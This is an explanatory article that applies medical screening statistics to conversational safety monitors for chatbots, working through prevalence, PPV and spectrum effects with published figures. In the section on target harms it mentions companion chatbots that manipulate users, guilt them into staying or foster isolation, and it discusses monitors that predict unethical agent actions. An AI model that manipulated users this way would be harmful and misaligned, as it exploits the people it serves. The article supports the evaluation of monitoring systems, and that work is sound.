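# Judging conversational safety monitors with the statistics of medical screening

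## What is a conversational safety monitor, and why judge it like a medical screening test?

A conversational safety monitor is a classifier that reads conversations between people and a chatbot and flags those in which the user seems to be at risk or the chatbot is behaving harmfully. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, and a monitor usually has two, flagged and unflagged. The monitor is separate from the chatbot and writes none of its replies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run monitors over their consumer products, which have far too many conversations for people to read.

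A monitor can miss a conversation that needed attention or flag one that did not. Any medical test that screens a large population for an uncommon disease can make the same two errors, and medical statisticians have long had terms for them. Most of those terms also apply to monitoring chatbots.

Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier is a good example of a conversational safety monitor. In December 2025 Anthropic described it as a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for moments when a user could benefit from further support. It flags possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) and fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, the user sees a banner with ways to chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in their country. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of verified helplines,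 supplies the contacts. According to Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude. Users can dismiss the banner for about two hours.

### What a monitor reads

Some monitors read what the user writes, some read what the chatbot writes, and some read the whole conversation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of openly released monitors that covers most of these possibilities. One version receives the dialogue so far and judges either the user's latest message or the chatbot's latest reply, as two separate tasks. Another scores the reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the chatbot is still producing it, so the operator can cut off a harmful answer before it is finished.

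A monitor often needs the earlier messages in a conversation to tell whether "I can't do this any more" is about a job or about staying alive. Its error rates also depend on whether a company counts errors per message, per conversation or per user. The examples below count them per conversation.

### What a flag can trigger

A helpline banner is among the mildest consequences. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon switch some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the switch happens message by message and is temporary.

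Other flags reach people outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system in which a flag on a teenager's linked account goes first to a small team of trained reviewers. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extended the idea to adults, who can nominate one person in advance. When the monitor flags one of these users, ChatGPT first tells them that it may notify their contact. Reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the chat.

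Flags can also lead to sanctions. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it sends conversations about planned harm to others to reviewers who can ban accounts, and that it may refer imminent threats to the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Anthropic's classifiers flag users who say they are under 18, and the company disables an account once it confirms that the owner is a minor. Where the monitor reads the chatbot's replies, the usual action is simply to block a flagged reply, as OpenAI does automatically when its classifiers identify a reply as going against the model's safety training.

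The harm from a wrong flag varies a lot. Someone who has no use for Claude's banner can close it, while a mistaken alert to a parent is harder to undo. Anthropic has nevertheless said it would rather offer support that nobody needed than miss a person who could use it, and OpenAI has said it accepts some alerts when there is no real danger because it thinks staying silent is worse. That preference matters when choosing the threshold, the score above which a monitor flags a case.

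### Two target harms

A monitor's target harm is the condition it is meant to detect. Risk in the user and bad behaviour by the chatbot are two target harms that are easy to confuse, but they can occur separately. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. In such a conversation, the user is at risk and the chatbot has failed. If the chatbot had offered a helpline number, it would have behaved better, but the user would have been in just as much danger when the conversation began. Conversely, a companion chatbot can use guilt to keep a contented user from logging off.

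Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, built a monitor for that second sort of case. Their system, SHIELD, is a general-purpose language model instructed to look for five patterns in companion chatbots: encouraging over-attachment, violating consent or boundaries, taking part in abusive roleplay, manipulating users to prolong the conversation, and reinforcing social isolation. SHIELD might well not flag a conversation in which a chatbot treats a suicidal user kindly, because the chatbot is not doing the kind of harm SHIELD is meant to detect.

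Categories with similar names can hide the difference. Qwen3Guard has a category for suicide and self-harm, but the Qwen Team defines it as content that advocates, directly encourages or details methods of self-harm. A user who writes that life is no longer worth living has done none of those things. Test data can hide the difference too. As *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out, nearly every harmful reply in the usual datasets is harmful from its first token, so a monitor can score well at judging replies by reading only the user's prompt.

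Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest large model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of longer test scenarios. Both figures measure the chatbot's responses, and Anthropic gave no error rates in the post for the classifier that triggers the banner. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit, found that Claude showed crisis resources when its testers signalled a crisis. This is useful outside evidence that the safeguards respond to obvious cases, but it does not measure how often the classifier misses a veiled case or interrupts somebody who is fine.

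Even within one product, the target harm must be defined before errors can be counted. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm includes users who want advice on helping someone else and users working with fiction that has significant themes of suicide. Suppose a novelist drafting a scene about suicide gets the banner. That flag is correct if the target is "a moment when support resources may help", but it is a false alarm if the target is suicidal intent in the user.

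### Why monitoring resembles screening

The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners defines screening, in *Screening, case finding and prevention principles*, as examining people without symptoms to classify them as likely or unlikely to have a disease. They are offered a test because they belong to a population, such as women of a certain age. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares the test to a sieve that most people pass through. Those who remain have tested positive, which means they have a higher chance of having the condition. This is not a diagnosis, so the health service offers them further investigation.

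Most people screened for a disease will never have it, but some of them will still test positive. The UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) lists false positives, anxiety and unnecessary follow-up among the inherent features of screening. Even when a test is promising, the committee therefore asks for convincing evidence that the programme does more good than harm overall.

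A monitor on a general chatbot is much like a medical screening test. It reads the conversations of people who came for help with recipes, code or homework, few of whom are in danger, and picks out a small group for some further step.

The comparison with medical screening is imperfect. According to the NHS guide, screening should always be a personal choice, but a user of Claude can choose only how to respond to the banner, after the classifier has read the conversation. Some users also state their distress outright, which makes them more like patients who go to a clinic with symptoms. And the second, more careful test is sometimes missing. OpenAI's reviewers do roughly that job before a message goes to a parent or trusted contact, but a flag triggers Anthropic's banner directly. These differences don't affect the arithmetic, which requires only a test with two possible results and a condition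 that is either present or absent.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a hypothetical monitor screens 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. It flags 90% of the harmful conversations, catching 90 and missing 10. It correctly leaves 95% of the harmless ones alone but flags the other 5%, which produces 495 false alarms.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
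| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In medical terms, the 90 are true positives, the 10 are false negatives, the 495 are false positives and the 9,405 are true negatives. Every basic measure of a test is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by a total.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases in which the target harm is present | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
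| Sensitivity | Share of harmful cases that the monitor flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves unflagged | 9,405 / 9,900 | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | 495 / 9,900 | 5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 90 / 585 | 15.4% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged cases that are harmless | 9,405 / 9,415 | 99.9% |
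| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the monitor gets right | 9,495 / 10,000 | 94.95% |

You read sensitivity and specificity down the columns of the two-by-two table. They measure how likely a test result is given the patient's true condition. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) define sensitivity as the probability that an individual with the disease has a positive test. The predictive values, which you read across the rows, are the probabilities that a positive or negative result is correct. In *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, Habibzadeh (2025) argues that clinicians need the predictive values because they have a test result and want to know what is wrong with the patient. Similarly, a reviewer has a flagged conversation and wants to know whether the flag is correct.

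Confusing the two directions produces large mistakes. The invented monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations, but only about 15% of its flags are right. The other 85% or so are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is 5%, because that rate is a share of the 9,900 harmless conversations and not of the 585 flags. The negative predictive value is less impressive than it looks, because 99% of all the conversations are harmless and the absence of a flag raises that figure by less than one percentage point.

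Ben-Zion and colleagues published a real table of this kind. They put 100 test prompts to five chatbots, and one of the team, a clinician with experience as a psychotherapist, labelled the conversations. Those labels were the reference standard, the judgement treated as the truth when testing a monitor. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate conversations and missed 26. It wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate ones and did not flag the other 411. Its sensitivity was therefore 59.4%, its specificity 94.9% and its PPV 63.3%. SHIELD has much lower sensitivity than the invented monitor and almost the same specificity. Its PPV is still four times as high, because the target harm was present in 13% of its test conversations, compared with 1% for the invented monitor.

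### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is close to useless for judging tests for rare conditions. A monitor that never flags anything would miss all 100 harmful conversations but get all 9,900 harmless ones right, making it 99% accurate. The invented monitor is less accurate, at 94.95%, even though it catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations.

The reason is visible if accuracy is written as a weighted average:

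accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 1%, accuracy equals 0.01 times sensitivity plus 0.99 times specificity. Raising sensitivity from zero to 100% therefore adds only one percentage point to accuracy, about as much as raising specificity by one point. The weights also change with prevalence. If half the conversations in a test set were harmful, the monitor with 90% sensitivity would be 92.5% accurate and the one that never flags would be 50% accurate, so an accuracy figure means little without the prevalence.

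Medical writers warn of the same trap. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* gives the example of a test that finds 9 infected patients, misses 20 and correctly clears 300, for an accuracy of 94%. Ben-Zion and colleagues also ran SHIELD's instructions on Llama Guard 4, a model that Meta built to classify unsafe content. It flagged no conversations at all, yet it was right 87.1% of the time. The version of SHIELD that caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate conversations was right 90.3% of the time, about three percentage points more.

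## Why are most flags false when the harm is rare?

When a harm is rare, nearly everything a monitor checks is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are harmful cases. At a prevalence of 1%, the invented monitor in the two-by-two table already produced 495 false alarms and 90 correct flags. OpenAI's prevalence estimates for ChatGPT are well below 1%.

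### The formula for PPV

Suppose a monitor screens N cases with prevalence p. Of these, p × N are harmful, and the monitor flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − p) × N are harmless, and it flags a share of them equal to one minus its specificity. Dividing the flagged harmful cases by all the flagged cases gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

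For the invented monitor, the formula gives a PPV of 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%, as in the table. The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag. People who build classifiers usually call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall".

### How rare the harms are on ChatGPT

The estimates for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

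| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the reported numbers, and that its estimates might change materially. Some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

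A small percentage of users can still be many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October 2025 rates still held, about 1.35 million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls high-risk cases rare but gives no new rate. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) still cites the figure of 0.01% of messages.

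In a footnote to its October 2025 post, OpenAI compared detecting unsafe conversations to medical testing. It wrote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that the same share of messages, one in 10,000, contains possible signs of psychosis or mania. It concluded that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

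### A million messages

To show how many false positives that could mean, this example uses a monitor with a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%, the figures that *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reported for a crisis filter built by the health-technology company Verily. The example counts messages rather than conversations because the error rates are per message. The monitor screens a million messages, first at OpenAI's rate of 0.05% and then at 2%, a rate the paper used for its own projections.

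| Per million messages | Prevalence 0.05% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 500 | 20,000 |
| Harmful messages caught | 495 | 19,800 |
| Harmful messages missed | 5 | 200 |
| False alarms | 7,996 | 7,840 |
| PPV | 5.8% | 71.6% |

The number of false alarms barely changes between the two columns, because almost all the messages are harmless in both, but the number of correct flags rises 40-fold. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a PPV of 72% for this monitor, even though 94% of the flags would be wrong for a customer whose users send harmful messages less often.

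A monitor with a PPV of 6% is still useful for finding harmful messages. A reviewer would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen messages to find a harmful one, but only about 17 flagged messages. Counting flags would greatly overestimate the number of harmful messages, though, because the monitor flags 0.85% of all messages and only 0.05% are harmful.

### Likelihood ratios

The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds of harm are the number of harmful cases divided by the number of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the odds are 500 to 999,500, or 1 to 1,999.

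The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. It measures how many times likelier a harmful message is to get a flag than a harmless one. For the monitor in the example it is 0.990 / 0.008, or about 124. Dividing the number of correct flags by the number of false alarms gives Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

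Multiplying 1/1,999 by 124 gives odds of about 0.062, or one correct flag for every 16 false alarms. Dividing the odds by one plus themselves converts them back into a probability, which is again 5.8%. At a prevalence of 2%, the odds start at 1 to 49 and end at about 2.5 to 1, so the PPV is 71.6%.

The absence of a flag also has a likelihood ratio, which is one minus the sensitivity, divided by the specificity. Here it is about 0.01, so an unflagged message has about a hundredth of the original odds of being harmful, or roughly 5 in a million.

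In the odds form, the likelihood ratio describes the monitor and the starting odds describe the people using the chatbot. This separation holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to another, which they often don't. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when the likelihood ratio is larger than the odds against harm. A ratio of 124 meets this condition once prevalence passes about 0.8%. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the ratio would have to exceed 1,999, so a monitor with 99% sensitivity would need a specificity above 99.95%.

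### Why specificity matters more than sensitivity

If the company that runs this monitor wants a better PPV at a prevalence of 0.05%, it could change the two error rates as follows.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught per million | False alarms per million | PPV |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.0% | 99.2% | 495 | 7,996 | 5.8% |
| 100% | 99.2% | 500 | 7,996 | 5.9% |
| 99.0% | 99.6% | 495 | 3,998 | 11.0% |
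| 99.0% | 99.9% | 495 | 1,000 | 33.1% |
| 99.0% | 99.99% | 495 | 100 | 83.2% |
| 50.0% | 99.9% | 250 | 1,000 | 20.0% |

Raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% adds only about 0.05 percentage points to PPV, while raising specificity from 99.2% to 99.9% makes PPV almost six times as high. This is because the likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, and sensitivity can barely increase, while the false-alarm rate can still fall by a factor of ten or a hundred.

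In the last row, the monitor misses half of the harmful messages but still has more than three times the PPV of the original. Real monitors can differ in the same way. Nelson and colleagues also tested a general-purpose moderation model from OpenAI, which caught only 41.9% of the crisis messages but had a specificity of 99.9%. Its projected PPV at 2% prevalence was 89.5%, compared with 71.6% for the Verily filter. Someone choosing between the two on PPV alone would pick the OpenAI model, even though it missed more than half of the crisis messages.

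When harm is rare, PPV depends heavily on specificity, so a small uncertainty in specificity becomes a large uncertainty in PPV. The 95% confidence interval for the filter's specificity ran from 98.4% to 99.6%. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a specificity of 98.4% gives about 16,000 false alarms per million messages and a PPV of 3%, while a specificity of 99.6% gives about 4,000 false alarms and a PPV of 11%.

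### An older version of the problem

Computer security faced the same problem decades ago. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's activity logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor for such systems, contrary to what people had thought. "Base rate" is another term for prevalence, and the base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring it when judging what a positive result means.

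Axelsson credited the idea behind the approach to earlier work by Matthews and developed it in a longer article in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The article begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. The article then considers a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000 records.

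At that prevalence, a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If instead the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions and acknowledged that measurements were still needed, but the false-alarm rate would still matter most unless intrusions were vastly more common than assumed.

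Axelsson also recommended comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than with the number of harmless events. This is good advice for conversational monitors too. A false-alarm rate of 0.8% sounds negligible, but 16 false alarms for every harmful message gives a reviewer some idea of the work involved. Drawing on studies of people who run power stations and other industrial plants, Axelsson thought most operators would have lost trust in a system by the time half its alarms were false. This was an extrapolation, since there were no such experiments on intrusion detection, and applying it to trained reviewers of chatbot conversations is a further stretch.

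*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but that a system is useless if nobody responds to its alarms. It proposes a set of "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

### Messages, conversations and users

Axelsson had to decide what counted as one event, and chose ten log records. The article calls this the unit of analysis problem, the question of how much data a system must examine before one can say that it has missed an intrusion. For a chatbot, whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a user affects both the prevalence and the error rates.

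OpenAI's estimate for suicide risk is three times as high per user as per message, even though the user figure covers only explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. This is partly because one message in a week is enough to count a user. If 1,000 users each send 20 messages a week, and two of them each send five messages with signs of risk, the prevalence is 0.2% of users but only 0.05% of messages.

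The effect on the error rates can be even larger. If a monitor has a 0.8% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a user at least once in 20 harmless messages is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or 14.8%. With 0.15% of users at risk, only about 1% of flagged users would be at risk, even if the monitor caught all of them. Using OpenAI's 0.15% of users with the per-message specificity in the PPV formula would give 15.7%, nearly sixteen times too high.

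In practice, the errors would not be independent. A novelist writing about suicide might trigger dozens of false flags in a week while most other users trigger none, which would bring the share of users wrongly flagged below 14.8%. To find out how far below, a test would have to count users.

Changing the unit can change which cases count as harmful. OpenAI pointed out in May 2026 that the earlier messages needed to understand a request are sometimes in a separate conversation, so it now has a model write short, temporary notes about earlier safety-relevant context. A clinician who labels the request alone may mark it harmless, but one who reads everything before it may see a sign of danger, in which case a monitor that didn't flag it made an error.

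PPV, sensitivity, specificity and prevalence must all refer to the same unit and the same target harm, but published prevalence figures often don't. McBain and colleagues contrast the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania with Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. These figures don't contradict each other, because they describe different behaviour and differ in unit, population and period. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, McBain and colleagues want future studies to report crisis conversations, requests for clinical help and broader emotional use separately. That would at least stop people from using a rate for one as a rate for another.

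### Scoring monitors at a stated prevalence

Researchers can also build prevalence into the score they report. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this for monitors of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The monitor is given the early steps of a task, all of which look acceptable, and has to predict whether the agent will later act unethically. The benchmark pairs ethical and unethical versions of the same tasks, so its test data contain far more misconduct than would be expected in ordinary use.

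To correct for this, the researchers measure each monitor's sensitivity and specificity on the test data and put them into the PPV formula with a prevalence of 8%. They call the result Precision@π, where π is the chosen prevalence, and report it next to the false negative rate, the share of unethical cases the monitor misses. In their example, a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but at 8% prevalence only 44% of its flags are correct.

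Adjusting for prevalence changes which models look good. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, had the best average score on the paired data once the researchers excluded GPT-5-mini, which had generated the test cases. It missed only 13.9% of the unethical cases, but at 8% prevalence its precision was 34.9%, so about two in three of its flags would be wrong. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 30.8% of the unethical cases. The researchers counted a monitor as informative if its precision was at least 70% and its miss rate at most 25%, which they considered a lenient standard. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both conditions.

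The 8% is a rough estimate of how often AI systems misbehave. It comes from studies of how many user queries are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* uses as the closest available proxy. It is also 160 times the 0.05% of messages that OpenAI estimates show signs of suicide risk. At that lower prevalence, the detector whose flags were right 44% of the time would be right in about 0.45% of flags, or one in 223.

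Even GPT-5.4's perfect precision would be weak evidence that most of its flags would be correct at a prevalence of 0.05%. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases could still have a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms per million cases, and with GPT-5.4's sensitivity its PPV would be roughly 10%.

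## Why does a monitor that does well on a test set do worse in use?

The PPV calculations above took a monitor's sensitivity and specificity from a published test and changed only the prevalence. That works if both rates stay the same between the test set and real users, but those of medical tests often change when the patients do. A test makes most of its mistakes on borderline cases, so its error rates depend on how many borderline cases there are. Statisticians call this the spectrum effect.

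### Errors near the cut-off

Clinical studies can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, and this summary of it comes from Usher-Smith and colleagues.

Many diseases are a matter of degree. A person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, but any measurement is slightly off. A small error can produce a false positive for someone whose true level is 6.9, but it wouldn't change the diagnosis for someone at 12. Similarly, a pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or accompanying someone who is, than in the wider community, where some women are only a few weeks pregnant.

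Suicide risk is a matter of degree too. "I want to kill myself" and a question about a bill are both easy to classify, but "I'm so tired of all this" is not. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots' handling of suicide risk matched clinical benchmarks adequately at the extremes but failed systematically at intermediate levels. However, some of the studies it covers found that chatbots also underrated the most acute cases.

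Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how much this can matter. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, and finds two reports on it. The first compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The second tested a general population in which 10% had a bacterial infection.

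| | Hospital study | General population study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 32 | 9 |
| PPV at 10% prevalence | 78% | 50% |

Only half of the positive results would be right, but a doctor who relied on the hospital study would expect 78% to be, even after putting the correct prevalence into the formula. Correcting for prevalence fixes only part of the problem, because the study's sensitivity and specificity are wrong as well.

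Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues demonstrated the effect with real data in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (2021). They compared several COVID antibody tests with a laboratory assay that measures whether blood can neutralise the virus, using 856 samples from randomly selected residents of one German district. They then repeated the analysis without the 241 samples that had intermediate assay results. Sensitivity rose by nearly 10 percentage points for one test, by 9 for another, and by about 7 for a third, which reached 100%. Without the borderline samples, the results closely resembled the manufacturers' published figures. The researchers had fixed the exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they did not pick the cut-offs to produce a striking result.

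### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

One error rate can improve while the other gets worse. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity but higher specificity where the disease is rare. In a low-risk population, the few people who are ill tend to be just over the cut-off, while most healthy people are far below it.

Cervical smear tests show this pattern. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed results from 1,781 women who also had a more thorough examination. Among women attending for routine screening, the smear test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women referred to a clinic because of earlier abnormal smears, its sensitivity was 93% and its specificity was 60%.

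Many writers use "spectrum effect" and "spectrum bias" for the same thing. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "effect" because the variation is a natural property of tests and not necessarily a mistake by the researchers. Elie and Coste call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect, and call it a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios differ as well. Sensitivity and specificity can shift in opposite directions and leave the likelihood ratio about the same, so that a positive result is about as strong evidence in one group as in the other. But for the smear tests, the likelihood ratio of a positive result was 12.3 in routine screening and 2.3 in the referral clinic.

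Part of that gap arose because the people reading the slides knew the patients' histories. When pathologists read the same slides without the histories, the ratios were 9.0 and 3.9.

### Verily's filter on two datasets

The earlier examples used the sensitivity (99.0%) and specificity (99.2%) of the Verily crisis filter, a language model instructed to recognise eight kinds of mental-health crisis. Nelson and colleagues tested the filter on 1,800 messages they had generated with language models. Of the 900 crisis messages, 91.1% stated the risk outright and 8.9% were ambiguous. The other 900 were harmless messages about matters such as appointments, insurance and billing, picking up medication, and diet. Verily funded the study and employs most of its authors.

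Two clinicians labelled the messages and almost never disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99. High agreement is usually a good sign, but it would also be expected if the dataset had few borderline cases.

The filter missed 9 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 harmless ones. About 80 of the crisis messages were ambiguous, and even if all 9 misses were among them, the filter caught about 89% of the ambiguous messages. A larger share of such messages would have lowered its sensitivity only moderately. The harmless messages are the bigger weakness of the test, because they include messages, such as billing questions, that don't look much like crisis messages.

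The second dataset, 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a collection released by the chipmaker NVIDIA, was harder in this respect. Again, half the messages were crises and half were not. The clinicians changed 55 of NVIDIA's labels, including 29 from "unsafe" to "safe", so at least some of the harmless messages were close enough to a crisis for people to disagree about them. The filter's sensitivity barely changed, at 98.2%, but it wrongly flagged 56 of the 397 harmless messages, so its specificity fell to 85.9%.

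The false-alarm rate had risen 18-fold, and the likelihood ratio of a flag had fallen from about 124 to 7. At a prevalence of 0.05% of messages, the PPV would fall from 5.8% to 0.35%, which means about one flag in 290 would be correct.

Neither specificity would be right for a general chatbot, where most harmless messages are about things like recipes and code. If 2% of its harmless messages resembled those in the second dataset and the rest were as easy to classify as the billing questions, the false-alarm rate would be 0.02 × 14.1% + 0.98 × 0.8%, or about 1.1%. On a mental-health app where half the harmless messages were of the harder kind, it would be about 7.5%. Because the same filter's false-alarm rate could differ this much between products, a company would have to sample its own traffic to estimate it.

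### Tests that cover different harms

Nelson and colleagues ran two general-purpose filters, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA, on the same messages.

| | Verily | OpenAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, first dataset | 99.0% | 41.9% | 75.9% |
| Sensitivity, second dataset | 98.2% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity, first dataset | 99.2% | 99.9% | 75.6% |
| Specificity, second dataset | 85.9% | 89.9% | 88.6% |
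| PPV at 2% prevalence, first dataset | 71.6% | 89.5% | 6.0% |
| PPV at 2% prevalence, second dataset | 12.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% |

On the first dataset, the choice of filter seems to matter enormously for PPV. On the second, the three are statistically indistinguishable.

The OpenAI filter's specificity fell by 10 percentage points, much as Verily's did, but its sensitivity more than doubled, whereas a harder mix of cases would have lowered it. Sensitivity rose mainly because the first dataset includes harms the OpenAI filter was not built to detect. The filter caught 91.6% of the messages about violence towards others, but only 20.8% of those about psychosis and 9.7% of those about neglect. The second dataset covers only suicide and self-harm, which are among the filter's categories.

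This mismatch of categories explains only part of the difference. In the first dataset, the OpenAI filter caught 67.5% of the suicide messages and 70.2% of the self-harm messages, still about 20 points below its result on the second. Limiting the comparison to harms the filter is meant to detect therefore removes a little more than half of the 46-point rise in sensitivity. The rest could come from differences in the spectrum of cases or in how the messages were worded and labelled. The study can't separate these possible causes.

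The NVIDIA filter improved on both measures, but its training data had included some messages from the second dataset. Nelson and colleagues advise caution in interpreting its results on that dataset.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found similar differences for other kinds of harmful content. Hu tested 13 models on about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items. It missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories of harm.

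The mix of harmless items mattered too. Even the models with no strong tendency towards either error wrongly flagged more items from XSTest, which has harmless prompts that sound dangerous, than from ToxiChat, a set of online dialogues. Some results also depended on the wording of the task. Hu asked the models to answer A for "flag" and B for "do not flag", then swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks. In 4 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap changed which kind of error the model mainly made.

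### Conversations written for a test

A test set of single messages leaves out most of what a conversational monitor has to read. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) tested a monitor called ASTRA on 100 complete conversations between a user and an AI therapist. ASTRA is a version of GPT-5 with a prompt that defines eight risk behaviours, four by the user and four by the therapist. Three clinicians wrote the conversations, which were about 15 to 60 turns long. Their instructions were to make half of the risk behaviours overt and half subtle, such as a user describing life as pointless.

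| Risk behaviour | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| User has thoughts of self-harm | 100% (84–100%) | 100% (95–100%) |
| Therapist responds badly to self-harm | 74% (54–90%) | 100% (95–100%) |
| Therapist is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% (46–85%) | 99% (93–100%) |

The perfect result on users' self-harm is more impressive than it would be on a dataset like Verily's, because so many of the cases were subtle. But judging by the width of the interval, it rests on only about 21 conversations. The specificity of 100% is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%, and at that rate false alarms would far outnumber correct flags on a general chatbot. The human raters worked from the same written definitions as ASTRA. Their agreement with it shows that ASTRA can apply those definitions, but clinicians using their own judgement might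 have classified some conversations differently. Szoke says the results are not evidence that ASTRA is ready for real-world use.

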